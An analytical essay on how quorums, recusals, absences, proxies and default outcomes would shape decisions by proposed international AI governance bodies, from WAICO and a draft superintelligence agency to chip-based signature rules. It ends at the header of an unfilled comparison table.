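The GNSO distinguishes voluntary abstentions from recusals, which are abstentions that a councillor's obligations require. A councillor who has not studied the papers may choose to abstain, although the procedures discourage this. A councillor who is a lawyer may have to recuse themselves if a client is in a legal dispute over the matter, and must then also stay out of the discussion.

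GNSO councillors do not have to recuse themselves from a vote solely because they have a financial interest. They represent groups that the council's policies affect, so they may vote for a policy that would earn them money if they have disclosed the interest. ICANN's bylaws are stricter for its board directors, who may not vote on a matter in which they have a material and direct financial interest because they must act for ICANN as a whole, not for whoever nominated them.

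An AI council with company members would need one rule for votes on general standards and another for decisions about a single company. If companies had to sit out every vote that might affect their profits, they could hardly take part in writing general standards. But an order to withdraw one company's model is more like a court case, and a company should not judge its own case. A company could therefore vote on a testing standard for all developers but not on whether it had broken that standard.

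Somebody also has to decide when a member has too large a stake to take part. GNSO councillors judge this for themselves, which works only if they are candid. An ICANN review team can exclude a member from discussing an issue if most of the team finds a conflict of interest, but a majority could misuse this power to exclude an opponent. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement. Members have rarely observed this rule since 1960, when Argentina sat out a vote on Israel's capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil.

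It would be safer to make recusal automatic for the company named in an order and any member that owns more than a stated share of that company. An independent officer could rule on less obvious cases, such as a major customer or the company's home government, before the debate begins.

### A nine-seat board with two recusals

Suppose a nine-seat board needs six yes votes, two thirds of its seats, to order a company to withdraw a model. The company has one seat and its largest investor has another, so both must sit out. If the threshold stays at six, the order needs six of the remaining seven votes, or 86 percent. Each recusal then has the same effect as a no vote, so two of the remaining members can block the order, where four were needed before.

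The board could avoid this by reducing the denominator, seating neutral alternates or letting the recused members' group cast their votes. In the last two columns of this table, everyone attends and each voter independently supports a well-founded order 80 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent of the time. The last row assumes that the group always opposes the order:

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result if the other seven vote five to two | Well-founded order passes | Weak order passes |
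|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed denominator | 6 of 7 | Fails | 58% | 2% |
| Reduced denominator | 5 of 7 | Passes | 85% | 10% |
| Two neutral alternates | 6 of 9 | Passes if either alternate votes yes | 91% | 10% |
| Votes cast by an opposed group | 6 of 9 | Fails | 58% | 2% |

The simplest remedy is to leave members who must sit out of the total when calculating the voting threshold, because nobody has to find a substitute. The EU does this when its ministers vote on fining a euro country. ICANN's bylaws likewise adjust the Empowered Community's thresholds when the committee of governments must sit out a challenge to a board decision based on the committee's advice. Without an adjustment, any decision that needed four supporters would require all four remaining participants to agree.

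On a small board, rounding up limits how much recusals lower the number of votes needed. If one of nine members is recused, two thirds of the remaining eight is 5.33, so the order still needs six votes. If five are recused, two thirds of the remaining four is 2.67, so three people could order a company to withdraw its model. The board could prevent this by also requiring at least four yes votes.

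Reducing the denominator also gives supporters a reason to challenge their opponents' right to vote. If the nine members split five to four, the order fails because it needs six votes. If supporters get two of the four opponents recused, it passes by five to two. With a fixed denominator, the order would still need six votes, so the recusals would not help them. A board that reduces the denominator therefore depends more heavily on whoever rules on recusals.

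Neutral alternates keep the board at nine voters and remove that incentive, if supporters cannot choose them. The board could agree on a pool of experts in advance and draw from it by lot. The experts would have to hold security clearance, have no ties to the company and have enough time to read the evidence, which may be difficult when an order is urgent. A temporary alternate at the GNSO would not be neutral, because the appointing organisation chooses someone to represent its own interests.

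Letting the group vote preserves the balance between companies and other members, which is the reason for having groups. The GNSO's voting direction works this way, although the conflicted councillor still casts the vote as instructed. But other AI companies may oppose the order because they fear being next, or support it because it removes a competitor. If they always oppose such orders, the rule gives the same results as a fixed denominator.

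For an urgent order against a single company, the best choice is probably to exclude recused members from the total and require a minimum number of yes votes. Alternates are better for cases that can wait, such as a permanent ban on a model.

Recusals cause a more serious problem if the order also needs a majority in each group. Suppose the nine seats are split equally among governments, companies and civil society, and each group must cast two yes votes. If both recused members are companies, only one company can vote, so the order fails even if all seven eligible members support it. If the board instead counts only the eligible members of each group, the remaining company can veto an order against its competitor.

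The board could keep the group majorities for general rules and drop them for orders against individual members. It should also count recused members towards the quorum, as the GNSO's 2010 draft did for councillors who attended a meeting but abstained. Otherwise, if the quorum were seven and the two recused members left the room, one more absence would stop the vote.

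## Voting rules in existing and proposed AI bodies

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the newest international AI organisation, admits only states, so companies and civil society have no votes. Its Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are training and technical cooperation, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's work on AI, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.

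According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 7 of the founding agreement sets the Council's quorum at two thirds of all member states and requires the Council to seek consensus before voting. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

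If all 29 countries that signed in July 2026 become members, the quorum is 20. Magliveras writes that any 13 members could then carry a decision. But 13 of 20 is 65 percent, just short of two thirds, so a proposal needs 14 yes votes if all 20 members vote. His figure is right if one of the 20 abstains and the Council follows UN usage, which leaves abstentions out of the total. More abstentions lower the number further:

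| Abstentions among 20 members present | Votes cast | Yes votes needed | Share of all 29 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 48% |
| 1 | 19 | 13 | 45% |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 34% |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 28% |
| 11 | 9 | 6 | 21% |

Five abstentions among 20 members would not be unusual. About a quarter of the members taking part abstained when the UN General Assembly's Second Committee voted on the Russian AI draft in November.

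Because the quorum and the voting threshold are the same fraction, opponents gain nothing by walking out if everyone else attends. It takes ten of the 29 members to defeat a proposal by voting no, and ten to break the quorum by leaving. A walkout is more effective when other members are already missing. If five members are absent for ordinary reasons, opponents need nine of the remaining 24 votes to defeat a proposal, but only five of them need to leave to prevent the vote.

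Ordinary absences could be common because many members are developing countries with small diplomatic staffs. If each of the 29 members attends 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the Council reaches its quorum at 95 percent of meetings. If each attends 70 percent of the time, it reaches its quorum at 64 percent.

The rule also leaves open who decides that "every effort" at consensus has failed. Magliveras notes that the agreement gives no details of the chair's powers, and he expects the Council's rules of procedure to supply them. Until they do, a member that expects to lose a vote can keep asking for more talks.

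### An organisation that can start with three members

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) called the 29 signatories founding members. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that none of them belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Others joined soon afterwards. SESEC lists 37 countries, and the Chinese government counted 38 by November, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

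A government that has signed the agreement has no vote until it also ratifies it. According to Magliveras, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Xinhua reported that the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it on 6 November 2026, and the Chinese government said China was the first country to ratify. The Russian government has also accepted the agreement. The broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that the Russian foreign ministry would notify China, where the ratifications are deposited.

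It is unclear whether a third country has followed. Klerk, a Russian business news site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force. But it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and names no third country, so it may have confused the two events. It was therefore uncertain in early December whether WAICO legally existed.

The number of ratifications determines how many governments can decide:

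| Member states | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Absences that break the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 13 |

Magliveras warns that with three members, two could form a quorum and a decision could pass with only one in favour. This can happen only if the second member does not vote against the proposal. If that member does not object, the Council has consensus and needs no vote. If it objects and then votes no, the proposal gets one of two votes and fails.

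When all three members attend, any two can outvote the other, because two votes out of three meet the two-thirds threshold. But if one is absent, either of the remaining two can block any decision. If the third country to ratify were a small state without a permanent office in Shanghai, China and Russia would each have a veto at every meeting it missed.

Even a tiny Council could make decisions with lasting effects. It approves applications from new members and sets each member's yearly contribution, using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. It can also accept money from companies and individuals if the money does not distort WAICO's aims. Above all, the first members will probably write the rules of procedure, including any rule on abstentions, proxies or remote attendance. A country that ratifies later would have to accept those rules or find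 a majority to change them. It could leave, but only after giving at least a year's notice.

WAICO has no stated power to give orders to AI developers, so a decision by a few members would do limited harm at first. But Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. The low number of votes needed would then be a good reason to question them.

### The European convention and the UN panel

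The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is also open to countries outside Europe. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Magliveras reported after WAICO's founding that fewer than half of the eligible countries had signed the convention and none had ratified it.

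The convention creates a Conference of the Parties but sets no quorum or voting threshold for it. The conference must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the convention's entry into force. Until then, the effect of an absence is unsettled. Only parties that attend the meeting have a say in the rules, and any of them can hold out for rules that suit it. The convention has no fallback if the parties cannot agree in time.

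These rules will have to set the EU's number of votes. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the convention and attached the text to its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). If the EU joins but its member states do not join separately, the standard clause would give it no votes, as it does under the Marrakesh Treaty.

Amending the convention is much harder than running the conference. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a government that never replies can block it indefinitely. Suppose the convention has 30 parties, all in favour of an amendment, and each has a 95 percent chance of completing its paperwork within three years. The chance that all 30 finish in time is only 21 percent. The International Maritime Organization solved this problem with tacit acceptance, which the convention does not use.

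Absences matter less on the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed by vote in February 2026. They serve as individual experts, so a government does not lose a vote when one of them misses a meeting. The panel can also describe two opposing views in a report when its members disagree, whereas a regulatory council must either order a developer to stop or let it continue. Magliveras adds that neither the panel nor the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, can produce binding law.

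Absences can still distort an expert report. If a panel's three specialists on biological weapons miss the meeting that approves the chapter on those weapons, the remaining 37 members might endorse a conclusion that none of them is qualified to judge. A quorum of half the panel would not prevent this. Circulating the draft to all 40 members and publishing any dissent would be a better safeguard than a higher attendance requirement.

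### A 15-seat agency for superintelligence

The 15-seat council in the examples so far closely resembles one in a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article III* of the draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would restrict the computing power used to train models, the size of unmonitored computer clusters and some kinds of research.

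The agency would have an Executive Council with 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and all the parties would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote and, unlike in the Security Council, no member would have a veto. The quorum would be two thirds of the members, or ten.

The draft states most of its voting thresholds without specifying the denominator:

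| Decision | Threshold in the draft | Yes votes needed if ten attend and the total is votes cast | Yes votes needed if the total is all 15 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | "A majority" | 6 | 8 |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Two thirds | 7 | 10 |
| Keep an emergency change in force | A majority of members present and voting | 6 | Does not apply |

The last row comes from a sentence on "matters of substance", on which the Executive Council should seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. A challenge inspection is surely a matter of substance, which suggests that a majority for inspections is also a majority of votes cast. But in the same sentence, members vote on whether to "accept the changes", which fits an amended compute limit much better than an inspection. A government facing an inspection would have good reason to argue that a majority means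 eight of the 15 members.

In the example vote of seven to three, with two abstentions and three absences, the inspection goes ahead under one reading but not the other. The choice of reading would often affect the outcome. In the earlier example with nine supporters and six opponents, counting all seats instead of votes cast roughly halved the chance of passing. Adding one phrase to the treaty would make clear which reading applies.

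The draft also requires a vote in favour of an inspection, so the members who want one must attend. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. Article III does not exclude the country facing inspection from the vote. If China held a seat, it could vote on an inspection of a Chinese data centre, or leave to help prevent a quorum.

The high quorum gives opponents of a measure a reason to walk out. In the example vote, 12 members are present. If the three opponents leave, nine remain, and an inspection that would have been approved by seven votes to three cannot take place. With a quorum of eight, the same walkout would not have blocked the inspection.

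Vacant seats could cause similar trouble. Five of the ten elected seats come up for election each year. If the parties cannot agree on who should fill them, the Executive Council has only ten members left. "Two-thirds of the Executive Council" could then mean ten members if vacant seats count, so that one absence stops all business, or seven if they do not.

### How six absences could end an emergency limit

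If waiting for the Executive Council to meet would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General could immediately change the limits on training compute, the size of clusters under the treaty or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Suppose the Director-General lowers the compute limit after a new training method turns out to be dangerous. Nine members want to keep the lower limit and six want to end it. If all 15 attend, the lower limit stays by nine votes to six. If the six opponents stay away, only nine members are present, one short of the quorum. The council cannot vote, and the lower limit lapses on the thirty-first day.

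Six members can therefore achieve by staying away what would otherwise take eight no votes. They also avoid voting publicly for weaker limits. The 24-hour deadline for reaching consensus does not prevent this, because the vote that follows still needs a quorum. If enough members attend but the vote is tied, the Executive Council rejects the change under the draft.

The five permanent members could not prevent a quorum alone, but if they all boycotted, all ten elected members would have to attend. If each attended 80 percent of the time, all ten would be present at only 11 percent of meetings. With four weekly attempts during the 30 days, the Executive Council would have a 37 percent chance of reaching a quorum at least once. If remote participation raised each member's attendance to 95 percent, that chance would rise to 97 percent.

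Accidental absences are a much smaller danger than a boycott. They would seldom leave the Executive Council short of its quorum of ten, and if they did, the Council could try again within the 30 days. The draft also appears to require only one approval, after which the change stays in force without monthly renewals.

The Director-General might respond to a boycott by reissuing the same change for another 30 days. Article III neither allows nor forbids this. If it is allowed, a boycott achieves little, but one official could keep an emergency limit in place for years without the Executive Council's approval. If it isn't, the six opponents can end the change by staying away until the first 30 days run out.

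The emergency power also depends on there being a Director-General. Appointing one takes two thirds of the vote, so six opponents can block every candidate when all 15 members vote. Article III names no deputy and does not let an outgoing Director-General stay until a successor takes office, so if candidates were blocked, nobody could use the emergency power once the term ended. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in much the same way until the body had no members.

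### A council that begins with two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) proposes a much smaller council. This Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and could later admit other countries with significant power or influence over AI development.

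They argue that no agreement can work without these two governments, and that it will be easiest to adapt if few parties have to approve a change. On the 15-seat council, the United States and China could lose a vote by 13 to two and would then have to carry out a decision that both opposed. It seems unlikely that either would accept that at the start. But with a two-member council, every other country in the coalition would have to follow limits on which it had no vote.

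In a council of two, a majority means both members, so each government in effect has a veto. A quorum does not help. If it is two, either government can stop a meeting by not attending, and if it is one, either can decide alone. The important choice is therefore whether silence blocks a proposal or counts as consent. Suppose a technical secretariat circulates proposals with a deadline, and each government replies in time to 90 percent of them, independently of the other:

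| Effect of silence | Chance of passing if both governments are in favour | Chance of passing if one is opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Silence blocks the proposal | 81% | 0% |
| Silence counts as consent | 100% | 10% |

The US and Chinese governments would rarely miss a deadline by accident when a proposal mattered to them, so the rule on how to count silence would mostly affect deliberate silence. If silence blocks a proposal, a government can hold up a stricter limit for months while claiming to study it. Counting silence as consent would force that government to object openly, and the other would then know its position.

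The effect of a deadlock would depend on the subject. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the total number of calculations used in training). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from the coalition's authorities, so a failure to approve would stop them. But if the two governments failed to agree on a new threshold, the old one would stay in force.

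An unchanged threshold would slowly become more permissive. As Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data allow developers to train more capable models with the same computing power. Suppose this efficiency doubles every year. After two years of deadlock, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP does today, which is roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Whatever the rule on silence, a government that wanted looser limits could get them by objecting whenever a lower threshold was proposed.

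A deadlock would do less damage to verification. The agreement supports separate efforts by the United States and China to check compliance, including through their intelligence services, and these would not need a joint vote. In the 15-seat agency, by contrast, a challenge inspection needs the Executive Council's approval.

If each new member also had to consent, the council would gradually lose the advantage of being small. With the same 90 percent chance that each member replies in time, a proposal that everyone supports passes 81 percent of the time with two members, 73 percent with three and 59 percent with five. The coalition would therefore have to change its voting rule as it grew, and the first two members would have to agree to give up their vetoes.

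So far, the United States and China have only an AI dialogue, announced in September 2026, which The Business Times describes as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails on their technology contest. The two governments can exchange information without a voting rule, but they would need one once they set joint limits.

### Rules built into AI chips

Governments and companies would still have to carry out any decision these councils made. Some AI hardware researchers want to build part of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could contain rules about its use, such as a limit on the number of chips that work together. It would install a new rule only if at least k of n states had signed it.

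A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each of the n states would hold one key, and the chip would count the valid signatures. The votes would be counted against all n states, including absent ones, so a missing signature would have the same effect as a no, whether the state opposes the update, its official is on holiday, or its government has collapsed.

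The choice of k involves a compromise between reliability and security. In this table, 12 of 15 states support an update and each of the 12 has a 90 percent chance of signing in time:

| Signatures required (k) | Missing signatures that block an update | Chance that the update passes | Keys a thief would need to install a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | over 99% | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 89% | 10 |
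| 12 | 4 | 28% | 12 |

Collecting signatures has practical advantages over a meeting, since officials can sign from their capitals, nobody can break a quorum, and a small state needs only one trusted official with a key. But problems are much harder to fix. When the International Whaling Commission was stuck over its quorum, the acting chair found a workable interpretation of the existing rule, whereas nobody can reinterpret a rule that a chip checks automatically.

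Lost keys are the worst case, because if ten of 15 signatures are necessary and six states lose their keys, no update can ever pass again. Replacing the lost keys would also require an update, which would need ten signatures. States would have to keep secure backups and replace any lost key while at least ten others still worked. Suspended members pose the same problem because they continue to count until the others sign an update that removes them.

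A council's voting rule also has to match the number of signatures the chips require. At the proposed superintelligence agency, six members could keep an emergency limit in force at a meeting of ten. If the chips required eight signatures, the decision would be valid, but the six would need signatures from two members that had voted no or stayed away to install it. The treaty could oblige every member to sign whatever the council adopted, but a member willing to boycott the vote might also refuse to sign. Giving some of the signing keys to the agency's own officials would be more reliable, but governments might not trust them with that power.

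The emergency power would face the same obstacle. A Director-General could change the formal limit within minutes, but the chips would keep applying the old one until enough governments had signed.

Designers could give every chip a licence that expires unless enough states renew it, so that missing signatures would stop the chips instead of leaving them under the old rules. This would press governments to agree, but a boycott could also cut off hospitals and other harmless users that depend on the chips. Signatories could reduce that danger by letting expired chips run existing models but not train new ones, if the hardware could reliably distinguish the two uses.

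The proposals differ in whether opponents do better by staying away or by voting no. The next table assumes that all other members attend or reply, and vote in favour:

| Decision | Absences needed to stop it | No votes needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, with 29 members | 10 | 10 |
| Superintelligence agency, emergency change | 6 | 8 |
| Two-member council, if silence blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Chips that need 10 of 15 signatures | 6 | 6 |
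| Amendment to the European convention | 1 | 1 |

Only the superintelligence agency gives opponents more power when they are absent than when they vote, because its quorum is higher than the majority it requires.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Governments might also build advanced AI together instead of only regulating it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, have discussed Intelsat as a model for such a project. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation that owned communications satellites, and its members' votes depended on how much they had invested. Votes in a joint AI project would similarly depend on how much of the project each member owned.

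When votes are weighted by equity, some absences matter far more than others. Suppose a project has five members that own 45, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent (the largest share is the same as the EU's in the fusion project ITER), and major decisions need 60 percent of the votes. If that threshold is a share of all equity, not just the equity of members present, the largest owner can block a major decision by staying away, because the other four have only 55 percent between them.

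Not counting absent owners creates the opposite problem. The four members present hold 55 percent of the equity and need 60 percent of that, or 33 percent of the total, to pass a decision. The two owners with 20 and 15 percent could then commit the whole project, including the money of the absent member that paid for nearly half of it. The project could prevent this by requiring a quorum of, say, two thirds of the equity, but the largest owner could then block any meeting by staying away.

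Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, gave its board a way to decide questions of substance when a large investor was absent. The board could decide either with two thirds of the weighted votes, provided that at least four governors were in favour, or with the support of all but three governors, however small their investments. No governor could normally cast more than 40 percent of the votes.

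In a joint AI project with 15 members, the second method would let the other 12 act if the three largest investors were absent. A fourth absence would block a decision, so the small investors would have to attend reliably. Even a valid decision might have no effect. If the largest investor hosted the data centres, the other members could outvote it on a training run but could not switch off the computers.

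## Choosing rules for a body that oversees frontier AI developers

A council that oversees frontier AI developers would make decisions that differ in urgency, cost and how easily the council could undo them. A single voting rule would be simpler to negotiate, but it would give an absence the same effect on a seven-day pause as on a change to the founding agreement. Three options for a council of 15 members with one vote each illustrate the difference. No government has proposed any of them.

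- The ten-vote option requires ten yes votes out of 15 seats for every decision. It has no quorum and allows no proxies.
- The votes-cast option requires more yes votes than no votes, and at least eight members must be present at the vote. A member may hold any number of discretionary proxies.
- The mixed option has a separate rule for each type of decision.

Under the ten-vote and votes-cast options, nothing changes if the council fails to decide.

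### The reliability of a ten-vote threshold

Suppose that everyone who attends votes yes, that each member attends with probability a, and that absences are independent. The chance of at least ten yes votes is the sum, for i from 10 to 15, of C(15, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)¹⁵⁻ⁱ, where C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of 15. At 90 percent attendance, the measure passes about 99.8 percent of the time. At 70 percent, it passes only 72 percent of the time, even though nobody opposes it.

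This formula holds only if one member's absence is unrelated to another's. Governments often stay away from the same vote for the same reason. In 1992, 58 countries missed the UN General Assembly's vote on Antarctica but took part in the votes immediately before and after it.

Suppose instead that six of the 15 members always attend together or stay away together, while the other nine still come and go independently. Each member's average attendance is the same as before:

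| Average attendance | Ten votes needed, all independent | Ten votes needed, six move together | Eight votes needed, all independent | Eight votes needed, six move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 90% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% | 99.6% | 89% |
| 70% | 72% | 68% | 95% | 76% |

Suppose each member of a fifteen-member council attends 90 percent of meetings. If members miss meetings independently, too few attend to reach a ten-vote threshold 0.2 percent of the time. If six of them always miss the same meetings, that failure rate rises to 10 percent, because only nine votes are left whenever the six are away. A good attendance record is therefore weak evidence that a council can act. Negotiators should also ask which members might stay away together, and whether the rest could still reach the threshold.

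If the six stay away permanently, no measure can get ten votes. The other nine can still reach a threshold of eight if no more than one of them is absent, which happens 77 percent of the time at 90 percent attendance and 20 percent of the time at 70 percent.

### Which default does less harm

Some votes will fail because too few members attend, so the council has to choose a default for those cases. The default can be restrictive, meaning an activity stops unless the council allows it, or permissive, meaning the activity continues unless the council stops it.

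The case for a restrictive default is that members can't allow a dangerous system to be released by missing a vote. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, describes Miotti and Wasil's argument that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence that their models are safe. If developers bear the burden of proof, it makes sense for a council without a quorum to approve nothing.

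However, a restrictive default lets absent members hold up harmless work, and a developer may have no way to satisfy them. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Without an end date, the default could therefore become a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

It also gives absent governments something to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this to AI chips that lock down unless a group of governments renews the chips' rules. Any government whose signature was needed could demand large concessions. The danger would be greatest if that government had bypassed the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only its competitors' chips. Aarne and Petrie also present the opposite view, that AI development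 affects everyone and should stop when a major government withholds its consent.

One proposal would require all the governments to agree to a new rule but let a majority extend the old one. A council that followed it would need fewer votes to keep a measure than to change it. But if very few signatures were enough for an extension, a minority could secretly extend an old, looser rule after everyone had agreed to a stricter one.

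A permissive default protects harmless work, but it also means that members' absence can allow the release of a dangerous system. It may also fail to prevent conflict between governments. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows a party to take "protective actions" against dangerous AI development elsewhere, including cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes. They set deadlines of hours and days in the hope that governments will wait for the council's ruling. If the council could not meet, the government most willing to act alone might make the decision.

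The choice between the defaults depends on the expected loss from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a training run is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous run continues, and C the loss from stopping a harmless one. If the council fails to decide, a restrictive default stops the run, with an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and a permissive default lets it continue, with an expected loss of p × H. The restrictive default has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C ÷ (C + H).

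Suppose the harm from a dangerous run is 50 times the cost of a seven-day pause. A restrictive default then has the lower expected cost if the chance that the run is dangerous exceeds 2 percent. A 90-day pause costs about 13 times as much, which raises that threshold to 20 percent. If inspectors estimate a 10 percent chance of danger, a seven-day pause should start by default, but a 90-day pause should need votes in favour.

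People who disagree about defaults often disagree about H. If the worst outcome is a damaging but repairable cyberattack that does twice as much harm as the week's pause, the probability of danger must exceed 33 percent to justify pausing. If the worst outcome is human extinction, almost any chance of it would justify a pause, and critics can reasonably object that this argument would justify stopping nearly anything. A council cannot settle that dispute in its voting rules, but it can limit the damage by keeping C small, with short pauses and exemptions for systems already in use.

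Better attendance makes the default apply less often, but in this calculation it does not change which default does less harm. That conclusion fails if governments choose when to be absent. A developer's home government can miss a vote so that a permissive default keeps a risky run going, and a rival can do the same under a restrictive default to keep a competitor's data centre idle. In both cases, the government that gains from a failed vote is also the one best placed to cause it.

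### Decisions that the council cannot undo

The council can lift a pause, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, studied a group that votes repeatedly on a step it can never reverse. Rejecting the step keeps the choice open, which is valuable in itself. They found that a simple majority often takes the step too easily. One reason is that voters see little benefit in waiting if they expect the others to take the step soon.

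In their model, the best policy may be never to take the step, even though a majority would sometimes gain from it in the short term. If an average of 40 percent of voters gain in the short term, this policy is best when the group values the next period at least 83 percent as much as the present one. They also found that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. That supports a high threshold for allowing a developer to publish weights and a lower one for a pause.

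*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, by Messner and Polborn (2012), also recommends a supermajority for irreversible projects, but adds that a society may be better off if it cannot postpone the decision. A council that can always vote again next month may delay a useful measure for years.

Moldovanu and Rosar's remedy is to require a margin for a final decision either way and to vote again if neither side reaches it. The council could require ten votes to allow publication of a model's weights and ten to forbid it for good. Any other result would keep the weights private until a new vote three months later. Absences could then delay the decision but not settle it permanently. The delay would still favour opponents of publication, but it is safer than publishing weights that turn out to be dangerous.

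The model assumes that everybody votes. If five of the 15 members are absent, a ten-vote threshold requires all ten remaining members to agree, which is much stricter than the two-thirds majority the negotiators probably had in mind.

### Rules for five types of decision

The mixed option applies these considerations to five decisions, with separate rules for lowering and raising a limit:

| Decision | Votes and denominator | Quorum | Proxies | Default outcome | Whom absence favours |
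|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order an inspection | Ten no votes out of 15 stop it | None | None | Inspection begins after 24 hours | Inspectors |
| Impose an emergency pause | Eight no votes out of 15 lift it | None | None | Chief inspector's pause lasts seven days | Supporters of the pause |
| Renew the pause for 30 days | More yes than no votes, with at least six yes votes | None | One directed proxy per holder | Pause ends | Opponents of the pause |
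| Lower a capability or compute limit | Eight no votes out of 15 stop it | None | One directed proxy per holder | Lower limit takes effect | Supporters of stricter limits |
| Raise a capability or compute limit | Ten yes votes out of 15 | None | One directed proxy per holder | Old limit stays | Opponents of looser limits |
| Amend the founding agreement | 12 yes votes out of 15, then acceptance by two thirds of the parties | Ten at the debate | None | Old text stays | Members content with the old text |

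Members can vote remotely on every decision. The home government of the developer concerned may cast its own vote but not another member's by proxy, and companies with seats must follow the rules on recusal. Only votes on amendments require a quorum. Other decisions require a minimum number of yes or no votes, which prevents a very small meeting from deciding for the whole body without giving members a reason to walk out.

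An unnecessary inspection wastes a few days and may expose trade secrets, but a missed one could leave a dangerous project undiscovered. The mixed option therefore lets an inspection go ahead unless ten members object. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar reversed vote. If all 15 members think a request is abusive and each has an 80 percent chance of voting in time, there is a 94 percent chance that enough of them will vote to stop it. Under the votes-cast option, eight members would have to meet before an inspection could go ahead, and allies of the inspected government could help prevent that meeting by staying away.

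A cap on inspections protects against harassment better than a vote does, because it works even if nobody attends. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, and the inspected country would have to give access within 24 hours. But their draft requires that country to approve the inspectors, so a government could delay an inspection by approving nobody. The council could avoid this by keeping a list on which each inspector counts as approved unless the government objects within, say, 30 days of the nomination.

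Waiting even a few hours for votes may be too long in an emergency, so the chief inspector or a deputy would order a pause alone. Scholefield and colleagues similarly propose that a network of national AI safety institutes should have authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The council could end the pause at any time with eight votes. The rules should forbid a second pause on the same evidence without a vote, so that the inspector cannot renew it alone. Proxies are of little use in an emergency, because a proxy holder may have no time to ask for instructions.

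Renewal has the opposite default because a pause does more harm the longer it lasts, and inspectors have had a week to gather evidence. With nine supporters, six opponents and 80 percent attendance, as in the earlier examples, the chance of winning three renewals in a row is only 65 percent. If remote voting raised attendance to 95 percent, that chance would rise to 98 percent. Under the ten-vote option, nine supporters could never renew the pause, even if all nine attended.

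Compute limits need regular updates as training becomes more efficient. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the suggested review periods range from a couple of months to a year. If efficiency doubles every year, as in the earlier example, one failed vote loosens the limit by 100 percent with annual reviews, but by only about 12 percent with reviews every two months. However, a small delegation would find it harder to attend six reviews a year than one.

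The mixed option deals with this by letting the secretariat propose scheduled reductions, which take effect unless eight members object. But the secretariat's estimate of efficiency gains then sets the limit unless a majority of the whole council opposes it, so the secretariat should publish its method and the treaty should cap each reduction. Raising a limit needs ten votes because a model trained under the looser rule would still exist if the council later lowered the limit again.

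Aarne and Petrie discuss the reverse arrangement, a ratchet under which rules can only become more permissive. It would reassure users that no later government could impose abusive controls. It would also force the council to start with very strict rules, since it could not tighten them when new dangers appeared.

An amendment can change the council's powers and its voting rules, so absent members need the most protection when the council votes on one. Even if every member supports an amendment, it gets the required twelve yes votes only 65 percent of the time at 80 percent attendance, but amendments are rarely urgent, so the council can try again. Because amendments are hard to pass, technical details should be kept out of the main text. In the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It*, a conference of all the parties can revise the annexes on the council's recommendation, and the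 conference's quorum is a majority of the parties.

### Four tests

The percentages in this table show how often each option would produce the decision described:

| Situation | Ten-vote option | Votes-cast option | Mixed option |
|---|---|---|---|
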